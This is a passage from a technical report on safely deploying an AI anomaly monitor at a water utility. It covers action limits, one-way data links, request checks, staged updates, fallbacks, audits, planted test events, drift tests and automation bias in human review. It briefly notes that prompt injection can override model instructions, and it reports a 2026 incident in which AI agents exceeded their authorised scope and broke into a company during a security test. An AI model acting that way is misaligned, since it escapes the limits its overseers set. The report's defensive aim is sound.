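Automatic action prevents only the harm that would happen while the monitor waited for a person to respond. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to respond, and treated water normally spends two hours in a tank before it reaches the first customer. Waiting ten minutes then does almost no harm, so the monitor can simply recommend an action. If the water goes straight to customers, the utility could let the monitor take a smaller step, such as holding the suspect water in a tank and supplying the area from another tank until a laboratory has tested a sample. This step is reversible as long as the second tank can supply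 the area.

A few emergencies, such as a chlorine gas leak or a worker caught in a machine, leave no time. Fixed trips in local controllers already handle these and are easier to test than a learned score. CISA advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, and recommends limiting any AI system's active control of a plant unless a person is involved. For the example utility, it makes sense to keep the learned monitor at levels 1 and 2, allow a short list of level 3 actions, and leave level 4 to the fixed trips and to people.

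### Limits that don't depend on the model

The utility needs limits that hold whatever the model outputs. An instruction such as "never change a pump setting" is not dependable, because a model can misapply it and a prompt injection can override it. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, as the research organisation METR reported in August.

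**Data should leave the control network by a one-way route.** A data diode is a link with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back into the network. It can easily carry the 2.2 megabits a second that the utility's sensors produce. Because the receiver can't request lost messages, the sender should repeat important ones. CISA also accepts arrangements without special hardware, as long as the control network pushes data or summaries out and the AI system has no standing access to that network.

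Older plants may struggle with this. According to The IT Nerd's 2026 article *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, security firm owner John Strand says operators can't even isolate some old systems without creating serious operational problems. A network tap, which copies passing traffic without sending any, may still work there.

A one-way link also rules out level 3 actions, because the monitor can't send commands over it. If the utility wants the monitor to take these actions, it needs a second route that carries only requests for actions on the approved list.

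**The monitor should have as few credentials as possible.** Even read-only access can be dangerous. An agent that investigates the message at 03:12 needs that site's logs and the duty roster, but it doesn't need the wiring and logic diagrams of every treatment works, which CISA says remain valuable to attackers for a long time. If each site had a separate password, one stolen password wouldn't open them all. The monitor should also have its own name in the logs, so that staff can tell whether a person or the AI changed a setting. Its servers should be able to contact only a short list of outside addresses. The SolarWinds back door had to reach its operators over the internet, so it couldn't receive commands on a server that lacked that access.

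**Ordinary software should check every request before it reaches a controller.** Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI threats, recommends treating settings from an AI system the way control systems already treat settings that an operator types in. According to Help Net Security, he suggests four checks. Applied to pump 08, which is running at 60% of its rated speed, they might look like this:

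| Request from the monitor | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Run at 160% of rated speed | The equipment limit is 100% | Reject |
| Go from 60% to 90% at once | Speed may change by 5 percentage points a minute | Spread the change over 6 minutes |
| Slow down to 30% | The normal range is 50% to 95% | Flag it and wait for an operator |
| Switch off the pump's overheating trip | This change affects safety | Wait for a person to sign off |

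The second rule matters because equipment can fail even when the final value is safe. A sudden change in speed can send a pressure surge down the main or trigger a safety trip that stops the station.

A person's approval is a reliable safeguard only if the utility verifies who is giving it. Plants often approve changes by phone or radio after someone recognises the caller's voice, and one in five respondents to the same survey had come across deepfakes aimed at site staff. The utility should take approvals through an authenticated login or call the approver back on a number it already has.

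**A cap should limit automatic actions per hour.** At the strictest threshold in the earlier table, the detector raises about seven alerts a day, so the monitor would rarely reach a cap of three actions an hour. If a bad update made the monitor classify every connection as an attack, it would block three connections and stop, instead of locking engineers out of every site. The software should then alert a person, because more than three attempted actions in an hour means either a real emergency or a broken monitor.

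The check should limit how many customers one action can affect as well as the number of actions, since a single valve can cut off a town. An intruder might deliberately use up the cap on actions by provoking three harmless blocks before the real attack. Separate caps for each site make that harder, and alerts must continue after the monitor reaches the cap. The local safety trips should have no cap.

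**Updates should go out in stages.** The utility could install a new version on test equipment first, then on devices that serve 500 of its 50,000 sensors for a day, then on 5,000 for a week, and then everywhere. Changes to thresholds, rules and instructions should go out the same way as changes to programs. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Each device should keep the previous version and return to it after two failed starts, so nobody has to drive to 50 pumping stations to repair devices by hand.

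Staging delays protection against new attacks, which is why security companies like to send detection rules quickly. For an urgent rule, the utility could shorten each stage to an hour, since a crash like CrowdStrike's shows up within minutes. But no reasonable delay would have exposed the back door in Orion, which went unnoticed for about nine months. Restricting the monitor's access and outgoing connections offers better protection against back doors.

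### When to stop relying on the AI

CISA recommends including in the emergency plan the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. The utility already has fixed limits to fall back on, so the main decision is when to switch to them. It should choose measurements that staff can't argue about at three in the morning. These limits are only starting points:

| Measurement | Limit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
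| An hourly test reading that should raise an alert | No alert, twice in a row | Staff rely on fixed limits and control charts |
| Age of the newest data | 2 minutes | The monitor loses permission to act |
| Automatic actions that operators reversed as wrong | 2 of the last 20 | The monitor may only recommend |
| Attempts to exceed the hourly cap | 1 | The monitor may only recommend, and an engineer investigates |

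The test reading helps operators tell whether a lack of alerts means that nothing is wrong or that the monitoring has failed. It should come from a dummy sensor and pass through every stage, so that a break at any stage causes the expected alert to go missing.

The limit of 2 wrong actions in 20 balances the risk of switching away from a good monitor against the risk of keeping a bad one. A monitor that gets 1% of its actions wrong would reach the limit by chance in about 2% of groups of 20. One that gets 10% wrong would reach it in about 61% of groups, so if the first group missed the problem, a second would usually catch it. Ordinary software outside the monitor should make the switch. A person should decide when to switch back, because an automatic return could leave the plant changing modes every few minutes.

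The effect on the utility depends on which part has failed. Without the language model, staff would face about three times as many alerts as one person on duty around the clock can investigate, so the utility should have a stricter threshold ready. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the detector raises about 20 alerts a day, which take 10 hours to investigate, but recall falls to 65%, compared with about 80% when an agent as good as AIDA is working. Managers can decide in advance whether to accept the lower recall for a day or call in more people.

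If the detector fails as well, pumps and valves keep running under their local controllers, and the fixed limits still catch dangerous values. These limits should run on separate software with separate updates. Otherwise, one faulty file could disable both the monitor and the limits.

### Running the plant by hand

The worst case is losing all central control, so that people have to visit each site, read the gauges and turn the valves. This is now a realistic risk for water companies. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall, but does it know about the elevator?* (2026) reports that by early August attackers had hit water systems in at least seven US states through controllers reachable from the internet. Operators lost monitoring or control, and in some cases water service suffered.

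The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in its November 2026 report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that keeping essential services running through an attack should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd, the report cites a survey of industrial companies in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

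That number comes from the ninth annual SANS survey of industrial security (2026), described in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026). SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Besides the 15% who said yes, 34% said partly and 40% did not know.

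These answers are all people's own estimates, and the question describes a much harder test than losing an AI monitor. The 40% may be the more useful figure, because those organisations could find out by trying.

Security leaders in the same survey were far more confident. All of them expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the office computers. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage by hand for a time. Some of the difference comes from the question, because an attack on office computers can leave the control systems working. The survey also included fewer leaders than practitioners. But only 14% of the leaders said they routinely ran technical tests, so most had little evidence for their confidence.

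Many more organisations have a plan than can carry it out for two days. In an earlier SANS survey, from 2023, 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. The questions in the two surveys differed, so the results don't show that the industry has got worse.

The number of trained people may be the tightest limit. Suppose the example utility has 200 pumping stations and tanks, that somebody must visit each one every four hours, and that each visit takes half an hour, including travel. That takes 600 hours of work a day. Forty trained people on 12-hour shifts provide 480 hours, enough for 160 sites, and they would be tired by the second day. The utility should decide beforehand which 40 sites it could leave unvisited.

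Relying on AI can also make people worse at this work, because they lose skills they no longer use. CISA lists this among the risks. Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that only 32% of respondents tested their recovery plans every year and 16% never formally tested them. In the 2026 survey, 29% tested annually.

Among organisations that test every year and have made control systems a full part of their recovery planning, 46% said they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are self-reported estimates, and the first group may simply be better run, but a drill still costs much less than a failed recovery.

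Exercises also have to include plant managers and frontline operators. Leaders said their exercises required these staff only 58% of the time, compared with 83% for the office security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that SANS recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

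The utility could run one site manually for a full shift each month and one district for 48 hours each year, with engineers ready to restore automatic control. Some drills should leave out the most experienced operator, since 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Once a quarter, control room staff could work a shift without seeing the AI's alerts. The monitor would keep running while an engineer watched for anything dangerous, and afterwards the staff could compare what they caught with what it flagged.

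## Checking what the monitor misses

Running one shift a quarter without the AI's alerts tests the staff more than the monitor, because at 20 events a month, only about one eight-hour shift in five contains an event. The utility therefore needs other ways to find out what the monitor misses.

People discover false alarms by investigating them, but a miss usually leaves nothing to investigate. A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no problems. CISA says operators should know how many false alarms and misses to expect.

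You can't tell much about how many cases a monitor misses from its number of false alarms. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compares two programs that labelled LinkedIn job postings for remote work, using the employers' entries as the correct answers. A trained classifier made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses, while a language model made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses. Someone who counted only false positives would have thought the language model was nine times better, although it missed slightly more postings.

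### What a random audit can show

The most direct check is to have a person examine a random sample of the data that raised no alert. Suppose they examine n sensor-hours and find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which drug regulators also use to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

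The example utility's detector scores 1.2 million sensor-hours a day, nearly all of which raise no alert:

| Hours audited, all clean | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed hours a day that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 12 |

At two minutes per sensor-hour, the smallest audit takes 100 hours of work. The largest takes 10,000, or about five people for a year.

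Even the largest audit proves little, because only about 12 sensor-hours a day contain an event. A monitor that caught nothing would pass the 3,000-hour audit 97% of the time and the 300,000-hour audit 5% of the time. At the budgeted threshold, the detector should miss about 2 event hours a day. To confirm a limit that low, the auditor would have to examine 1.8 million clean hours, which is more than the whole stream produces in a day.

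The limit also holds only if the auditor recognises every miss. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was and how many cases it covered. The utility can measure thoroughness by hiding 30 known events in the audit sample. If the auditor recognises 24 of them, or 80%, the limit for 3,000 clean hours rises from 1,200 to 1,500 a day.

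Random audits are useful for finding common failures, but they aren't enough on their own to certify that a monitor catches rare events. If a bad update had spoiled 1% of all sensor-hours, a random sample of 3,000 sensor-hours would contain about 30 spoiled ones.

### Auditing where misses are likely or costly

An auditor can learn more from the same 3,000 hours by choosing more of them from data that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and from equipment where a miss could hurt someone.

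In the bell-curve model used to set the threshold, nearly all the missed event hours fall within the highest-scoring 1% of the stream, or about 12,000 hours a day. If the auditor drew all 3,000 hours from that band and found nothing, the limit for the band would be 12 misses a day instead of 1,200. However, the auditor would miss any events with ordinary scores, such as an intruder using an engineer's real account.

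It is therefore better to divide the stream into groups, called strata, and to sample at random within each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model is right, with the model's own confidence scores defining the groups. The scores do not have to be accurate. The estimate is valid because the sampling within each group is random and each result counts in proportion to the size of its group. The utility might divide its 3,000 hours like this:

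| Group | Hours a day | Audited | Hours that each one represents | Upper limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 water-quality sensors | 9,600 | 1,000 | about 10 | 29 a day |
| Highest-scoring 1% of the rest | 12,000 | 1,500 | 8 | 24 a day |
| Everything else | 1,178,000 | 500 | about 2,400 | 7,100 a day |

If the auditor finds two misses in the high-scoring group, the best estimate for that group is 2 × 8, or 16 misses a day. One miss in the last group would give an estimate of 2,400 a day. That estimate would be far too uncertain to use, but the miss would be a good reason to examine more of that group.

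A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 24 hours from the water-quality sensors, too few to draw conclusions about them. *ProxyGuard* (2026) gives a similar example from tests of data-release methods. When a group makes up 2% of the records, an auditor may have to screen about 25,000 records at random to collect 500 from that group, so even a large audit can include too few of the cases that matter.

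In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) measured how much labour such designs save. Their method divides items into groups and, within each group, favours items whose model scores indicate likely errors. To keep this from skewing the estimate, it gives less weight to errors in items that had a high chance of selection. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, the estimate's average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling.

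Favouring high scores without forming groups can be less efficient than random sampling. It did slightly worse on breast cancer data, where the scores matched the errors poorly, with a relative efficiency of 0.92 compared with 1.65 for the combined method. The combined method was not always the best, however. The lowest error rate in these tests was 0.44%, more than 2,000 times the miss rate expected at the utility, so the utility may not get the same savings.

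The auditor should not see the detector's score or verdict. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends reading blind because people code the same text differently when they know the outcome. Whoever prepares the sample should mix the groups so that the auditor can't tell from the order which group an item came from.

Alerts that the language model or a member of staff closed need an audit too, and this audit is much more practical. If an agent as accurate as AIDA, the system described earlier, closes about 131 of the 142 daily alerts, it closes about 3,900 a month. An auditor who reinvestigated 100 of them and found every closure correct could estimate an upper limit of 3% for wrong closures, or about 120 a month. Alerts that the agent closed after its searches found nothing should make up a large part of the sample.

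### Planting test events

The utility can plant events itself and count how many the monitor catches, instead of looking for misses among millions of ordinary hours. If it plants 200 events in a year and the monitor catches 190, recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. This takes far less work than an audit because every test contains an event.

The result applies only to the kinds of event that the utility planted, in the proportions it chose. Suppose the monitor caught 148 of 150 planted pressure drops, all sudden, and 42 of 50 planted slow leaks. Its recall is then 99% for the drops and 84% for the leaks. If the utility's real events were split evenly between these two kinds, the monitor's recall on them would be about 91%. Its recall could be zero for a contaminant or a new form of attack that the tests did not include.

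*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for such tests. The researchers add known changes, both sudden and gradual, to real data at random times, and repeat each test 50 times. They decide beforehand how late a detection may come and count anything later as a miss. Before adding the changes, they shuffle the data to remove any already present, but the utility should keep its readings in order because many faults are visible only against the daily pattern.

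A leak planted to test the monitor must appear in every reading that a real leak would affect. If engineers lowered one pressure reading but left the neighbouring flows unchanged, the data would break a physical rule, and the monitor would flag that inconsistency rather than the leak. Adding a recorded past event to a different day's data avoids most of this problem. To simulate attacks, engineers can replay recorded network traffic into a copy of the logs, but they should run live attacks only on test equipment.

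Planted events could do real harm if somebody acted on them, so the utility needs a few rules:

1. **Change only a copy of the stream.** The false readings should enter just before the detector. Controllers, safety trips and the control room's ordinary displays must keep receiving the true values.
2. **Put one coordinator in charge.** This person works outside the monitoring team and keeps the list of tests on a separate system. The coordinator cancels the test if a real event or an alarm flood begins.
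3. **Stop before anyone acts.** The test is a success once staff decide to send a crew or close a valve. The coordinator then tells them it was a test, before the crew leaves.
4. **Remove the test afterwards.** The planted readings must not reach the training data, the regulator's reports or the archive of real events.

Staff should know that tests happen but not when, because people look harder when they expect a test. They should treat every alert as real until the coordinator says otherwise. A planted event should carry no tag that the detector, the language model or the staff could recognise. If an operator closes the alert after seeing normal pressure on the control room display, the utility should record that separately, because checking the display was sensible.

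Testing may also improve the performance it measures. With alerts grouped by cause, the utility's staff review about 930 groups a month, 20 of them real. Adding 17 planted events would nearly double the share worth acting on, and the earlier experiment on simulated alarms suggests that people judge alarms better when real threats are more common. This would help the utility, but measured recall would be slightly higher than recall without the tests.

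### Estimating misses with a second detector

Neither an audit nor a planted test says how many real events happened. A second detector can help to estimate that number. Suppose that over several months the first detector finds 80 confirmed events and a different one finds 60, of which 48 are the same. The first detector caught 48 of the second's 60 events, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all events, the total is:

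80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100 events

Together the two detectors found 80 + 60 − 48, or 92 events, so about 8 were missed by both.

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and health agencies use it to count unreported cases of disease. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version called Chapman's formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Chapman's formula also gives about 100 here, and it still works when the two sources share no cases.

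The method can reveal large gaps. In the Marche region of Italy, telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases of sudden limb paralysis a year per 100,000 children. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared those cases with hospital records and estimated the true rate at 3.84, so the telephone system had found about 14% of cases. The region could have suspected a problem even without the hospital records, because the reported rate was below the World Health Organization's target of 1 per 100,000. A utility can set a similar minimum. If pipes of a certain age normally spring ten leaks a year and the monitor finds two, it is probably missing some.

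The estimate is accurate only if the second detector is no more likely to catch events the first caught than events the first missed. In practice, both usually find large events and overlook faint ones. Suppose there are 100 events: 50 easy ones, which each detector catches 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each catches 30% of the time. On average, each detector finds 60 events, 45 of which the other also finds. The estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 45, or 80, which is 20 below the true number.

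Complete blind spots are worse. Suppose that, besides the 100 events in the first example, another 40 happened on pipes with no sensors. Neither detector could find them, so the counts of 80, 60 and 48 would not change and the estimate would stay at 100. The first detector's real recall would be 80 out of 140, or 57%, instead of 80%. The utility should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum number of events.

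Two lists alone cannot show whether their sources are independent, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes. A third source helps, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three, but found only one study that had done so. It also explains that two official databases can overlap too much because the hospital doctors whose diagnoses enter one are often responsible for reporting cases to the other.

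For the utility, repair records and customers' calls would be better second sources than another neural network trained on the same readings, because they do not depend on sensors. They also miss some events, such as leaks under fields where nobody lives. Staff must also confirm every event before counting it. If 12 of the second detector's 60 finds were false alarms that the first did not share, the correct estimate would be 80 × 48 ÷ 48, or 80 events instead of 100.

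### Signs that the monitor has failed silently

Audits and estimates take weeks, but a monitor can stop working in a second. A few simple automatic checks can catch such a failure quickly.

**Missing data should raise an alarm.** Every sensor should send 360 readings an hour, so software can count how many arrived and how many the detector scored. It has to count them for each sensor, because if 500 sensors stopped sending, the daily total would fall by only 1%, which could easily pass for normal variation. A sensor that repeats its last value will still have a full count, so the software should also check that readings vary.

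**A regular test signal must always raise an alert.** The previous section's dummy sensor sends an abnormal reading every hour. That reading should be only slightly above the threshold, because a much higher one could still raise an alert after a bad update had made the detector far less sensitive. A second dummy sensor should send normal readings, which must never raise an alert, to catch a detector that flags everything. A dummy sensor tests only the path its own readings take, so each site needs one. Separate software should receive the test alerts so that they don't count toward the staff's budget of 144 alerts a day, and it should sound an alarm when one fails to arrive.

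**The monitor's output needs a control chart.** CISA recommends using statistical process control to find outliers in an AI system's results. The utility could, for example, track the number of daily alerts on an EWMA chart. A fall from 142 alerts to 90 might mean that the network is calmer, that somebody muted a rule, or that an update changed the scores.

**When someone finds a fault that the monitor missed, engineers should trace where the monitor missed it.** If a customer reports a leak, for example, an engineer can replay the stored readings and look for the stage that failed. Perhaps no sensor was near, the score was too low, or the language model closed the alert. Each cause needs a different repair. This check takes little effort and uses real events, but people find these faults late and may never find those without obvious effects.

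### A drift test step by step

The utility can also test whether the data have changed since the detector learned what is normal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to do this. For one pressure sensor, it works as follows:

1. **Draw a reference sample.** An engineer takes 200 readings at random from a period that staff have checked. This reference stays fixed.
2. **Draw a current sample.** The engineer takes 200 readings at random from the past week, matching the hours of the day. Readings from one half-hour would be nearly identical and would not count as 200 separate pieces of evidence.
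3. **Compare the two samples at every value.** For each pressure, the software works out what share of each sample is at or below it.
4. **Find the largest gap.** This number is called D.
5. **Compare D with a limit.** For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit for two samples of n readings each is 1.36 × √(2/n). With 200 readings it is 0.136.

Suppose the reference pressure averages 5.0 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and the current average is 4.95 bar. That is the first month of the slow leak that monthly retraining would have hidden. Ignoring sampling noise, some of the comparisons would be:

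| Pressure, in bar | Reference readings at or below it | Current readings at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.85 | 7% | 16% | 9 points |
| 4.90 | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| 4.975 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5.05 | 69% | 84% | 15 points |
| 5.10 | 84% | 93% | 9 points |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so D is 0.20. This is above 0.136, and the test raises an alarm.

Running the test on 50,000 sensors with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 2,500 alarms each week even if nothing had changed. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the limit to 0.27, which is too high to detect the first month of the leak. Taking 1,000 readings from each period would lower the corrected limit to 0.12 and make the leak detectable again, if the readings are far enough apart to be nearly independent.

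Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days on census data that had not changed. The population stability index, a popular measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than 2 with 200. On average, the KS test raised an alarm on fewer than 0.5 of the 30 days. That looks too low, because 14 independent tests a day at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about half of the days. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The finding that the population stability index raises more false alarms on small samples is therefore safer to use than the KS and Bonferroni results.

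### How well drift tests work without labels

A label here is the confirmed answer to whether an item contained an event. Labels for most of the utility's data arrive late or never, so it has to look for changes in the readings and scores instead of watching the detector's error rate.

Such tests can find a change only if it alters the inputs. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets. One that used only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns, but its average rank was 13 out of 14 when they changed only the correct answers. The utility would face the second kind of change if a pressure pattern that was harmless in its old pumps was a sign of damage in a new pump model. Most detectors were also worse at finding gradual changes than sudden ones.

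Intruders can take advantage of this limit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns fraud and other risk decisions, describes attacks that a test without labels cannot detect, because they change the pattern of fraud while leaving the overall distribution of inputs the same.

Label-free tests can also raise many false alarms. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on artificial streams of 90,000 records with known changes. On one stream with sudden changes, five detectors that used only the data raised between 0 and 190 false alarms each, while six that tracked errors raised between 0 and 8. The results varied so much between streams that a utility would need to try a test on its own data to know whether it was reliable there.

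Even a correct drift alarm may not mean the detector has become worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them, and monitored two image classifiers. A test on the classifiers' internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for a test on their outputs. The researchers then made six changes to the internal numbers that left every output unchanged. The internal test raised an alarm on all six, and the output test on none. Neither classifier met the study's accuracy standard, but that does not affect the results for these six changes, which were designed to cause no harm.

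The opposite error is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulated copy of a survey dataset and gradually changed the strength of the relationships within it until a classifier failed. They report weaknesses that standard statistical monitors missed. The utility could do the same with a pump model by weakening the link between power and flow until the detector's recall falls too low.

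The cause of a change in the data matters as much as its size. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of estimating a model's F1 score without labels, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. The method that assumes customers have changed was off by 0.01 when customers had become less active, but by 0.16 when a data fault had replaced half of the activity records with zeros. The method that assumes a data fault was off by 0.41 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. At the utility, low flow readings might come from a wet summer or from a gateway that fills gaps with zeros, so staff should check the missing-data counts before they decide what a drift alarm means.

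On this evidence, a drift test is most useful for choosing what to audit. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) uses one this way for network traffic. In a company network, 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections, about 3%, had shifted from the previous month, and people needed to label only those. When only part of the traffic had changed, the test's recall was 84% and its precision was 50%. Those figures are averages over categories, so the precision for the changed connections alone may be lower. The utility should add sensors with a drift alarm to its audit as another group, and still sample the others.

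### A monthly check sheet

The utility can put these checks on one sheet, which a named person reviews each month. The limits below are starting points:

| Measure | Frequency | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test signal from each site | Hourly | Two missing in a row | Rely on fixed limits at that site and find the broken stage |
| Readings received and scored, per sensor | Hourly | Fewer than 340 of 360 | List the sensor as unmonitored and repair it |
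| Number of alerts | Daily | The control chart leaves its limits | Check recent updates and muted rules |
| KS test on readings and scores | Weekly | D above the corrected limit | Look for a data fault, then a physical cause, and add the sensor to the audit |
| 17 planted events | Spread over the month | 3 or more missed | Find the stage that missed them and retest |
| 3,000 unflagged hours, by group | Monthly | Any confirmed miss | Search the stored data for the same pattern |
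| 100 closed alerts | Monthly | Any wrong closure | Reopen similar alerts |
| Events found by customers or crews | Monthly | Any that the monitor missed | Replay the readings and find the cause |
| Two-source estimate of all events | Yearly | Estimated recall below 75% | Add sensors or another kind of detector |

Seventeen tests are too few for a useful monthly estimate of recall. If the monitor catches 16, the 95% interval is about 73% to 99%, so the utility should report recall over the past 12 months. The monthly trigger is still useful, because a monitor with 95% recall misses three or more of 17 tests in about 5% of months, while one whose recall has fallen to 80% does so in about 69%.

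The two audits take about 150 hours of work a month, close to one full-time job. If the utility can't staff that, it should cut back the random part of the audit of unflagged hours before it cuts back the planted events, because an hour of work on planted events yields more information about recall.

### Who checks the checks

A series of audits can stop after a few steps if each check is simpler and smaller than the one before and does not share its causes of failure. This answers the objection that if the monitor needs an auditor, the auditor needs one too, and so on without end.

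The detector processes 432 million readings a day and may contain millions of learned numbers. The auditor examines 3,000 hours of data a month, with 30 known events hidden among them as a test. Grading the auditor on those 30 requires only a list of the right answers. The program that waits for the test signal is also simple, since it needs only one rule and a clock. An engineer can check it once a quarter by unplugging a dummy sensor and listening for the alarm.

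The checks' independence matters more than their number. If the detector, the test signal's receiver and the missing-data counter all run on the same server, one crash stops all three. The receiver should have its own computer, power supply and phone line. The person who unplugs the sensor should not warn the sensor's maintenance team.

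## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

A person makes the final decision in audits, retraining approvals and severe alerts. Before the utility assigns these decisions to named people, it should ask how often human reviewers correct the software, because many laws and contracts are written on the assumption that reviewers correct it.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in a flight simulation for *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students watched the gauges unaided, while others had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the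 advice about 65% of the time, although the gauges correctly showed otherwise.

Experience helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast X-rays into standard risk categories. Each X-ray came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
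|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

All three groups looked equally good when the suggestions were right. A hospital with a mostly accurate system would therefore learn little from routine work about which staff could catch an error.

Suppose the example utility's agent wrongly closes four real alerts a day, as the simplest approach in ALERT-BENCH would have, and a person reviews every closure. A reviewer who corrects 20% of wrong verdicts would catch fewer than one of the four, and one who corrects 46% would catch about two. These rates come from reading X-rays, which is a different job from reading logs, so they are only a rough guide, but both are far below the full correction that "a person checks every decision" suggests.

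### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require a person to supervise an algorithm. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies cause harm of their own. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who reviews it. When something goes wrong, the reviewer, who had little say in the design, takes the blame instead of the agency or the supplier.

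This could happen at the utility. Managers would never let an agent that misses 40% of attacks close alerts on its own. But if the proposal adds that "an analyst confirms each closure", the same agent looks acceptable, even if the analyst has 90 seconds per alert and agrees almost every time. After a missed intrusion, the log would show the analyst's name on the closure.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification. He was writing about government decisions such as pretrial release, where nobody may ever learn whether a particular decision was right. A water company can test its oversight more easily, because it can plant events with known answers and measure how its reviewers respond.

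### When review works

The best evidence for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a tool that scored the risk to each child to show staff some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score. The researchers judged errors against the score the tool should have shown, which is itself only an estimate of risk.

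When people see an AI's suggestion also affects how much they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 participants, some of whom had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a utility that chooses its alert screen by staff preference may pick a less effective one.

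Training can help too. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training checked more of the plant's readings before accepting later ones, though some still checked too few.

Green is therefore right about review as many organisations practise it, but his objection doesn't rule out review under better conditions. Reviewers need time to read the records, at least one source that the AI did not supply, and authority to overrule its verdict without being penalised for slowness. The utility can test its own review by planting 20 wrong verdicts in the reviewers' queue each quarter, under the same rules as other planted events. If reviewers reject 8 of them, they correct about 40% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly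 19% to 64%. The utility should use that measured rate to calculate the recall of the whole monitor.

### Who decides what at the utility

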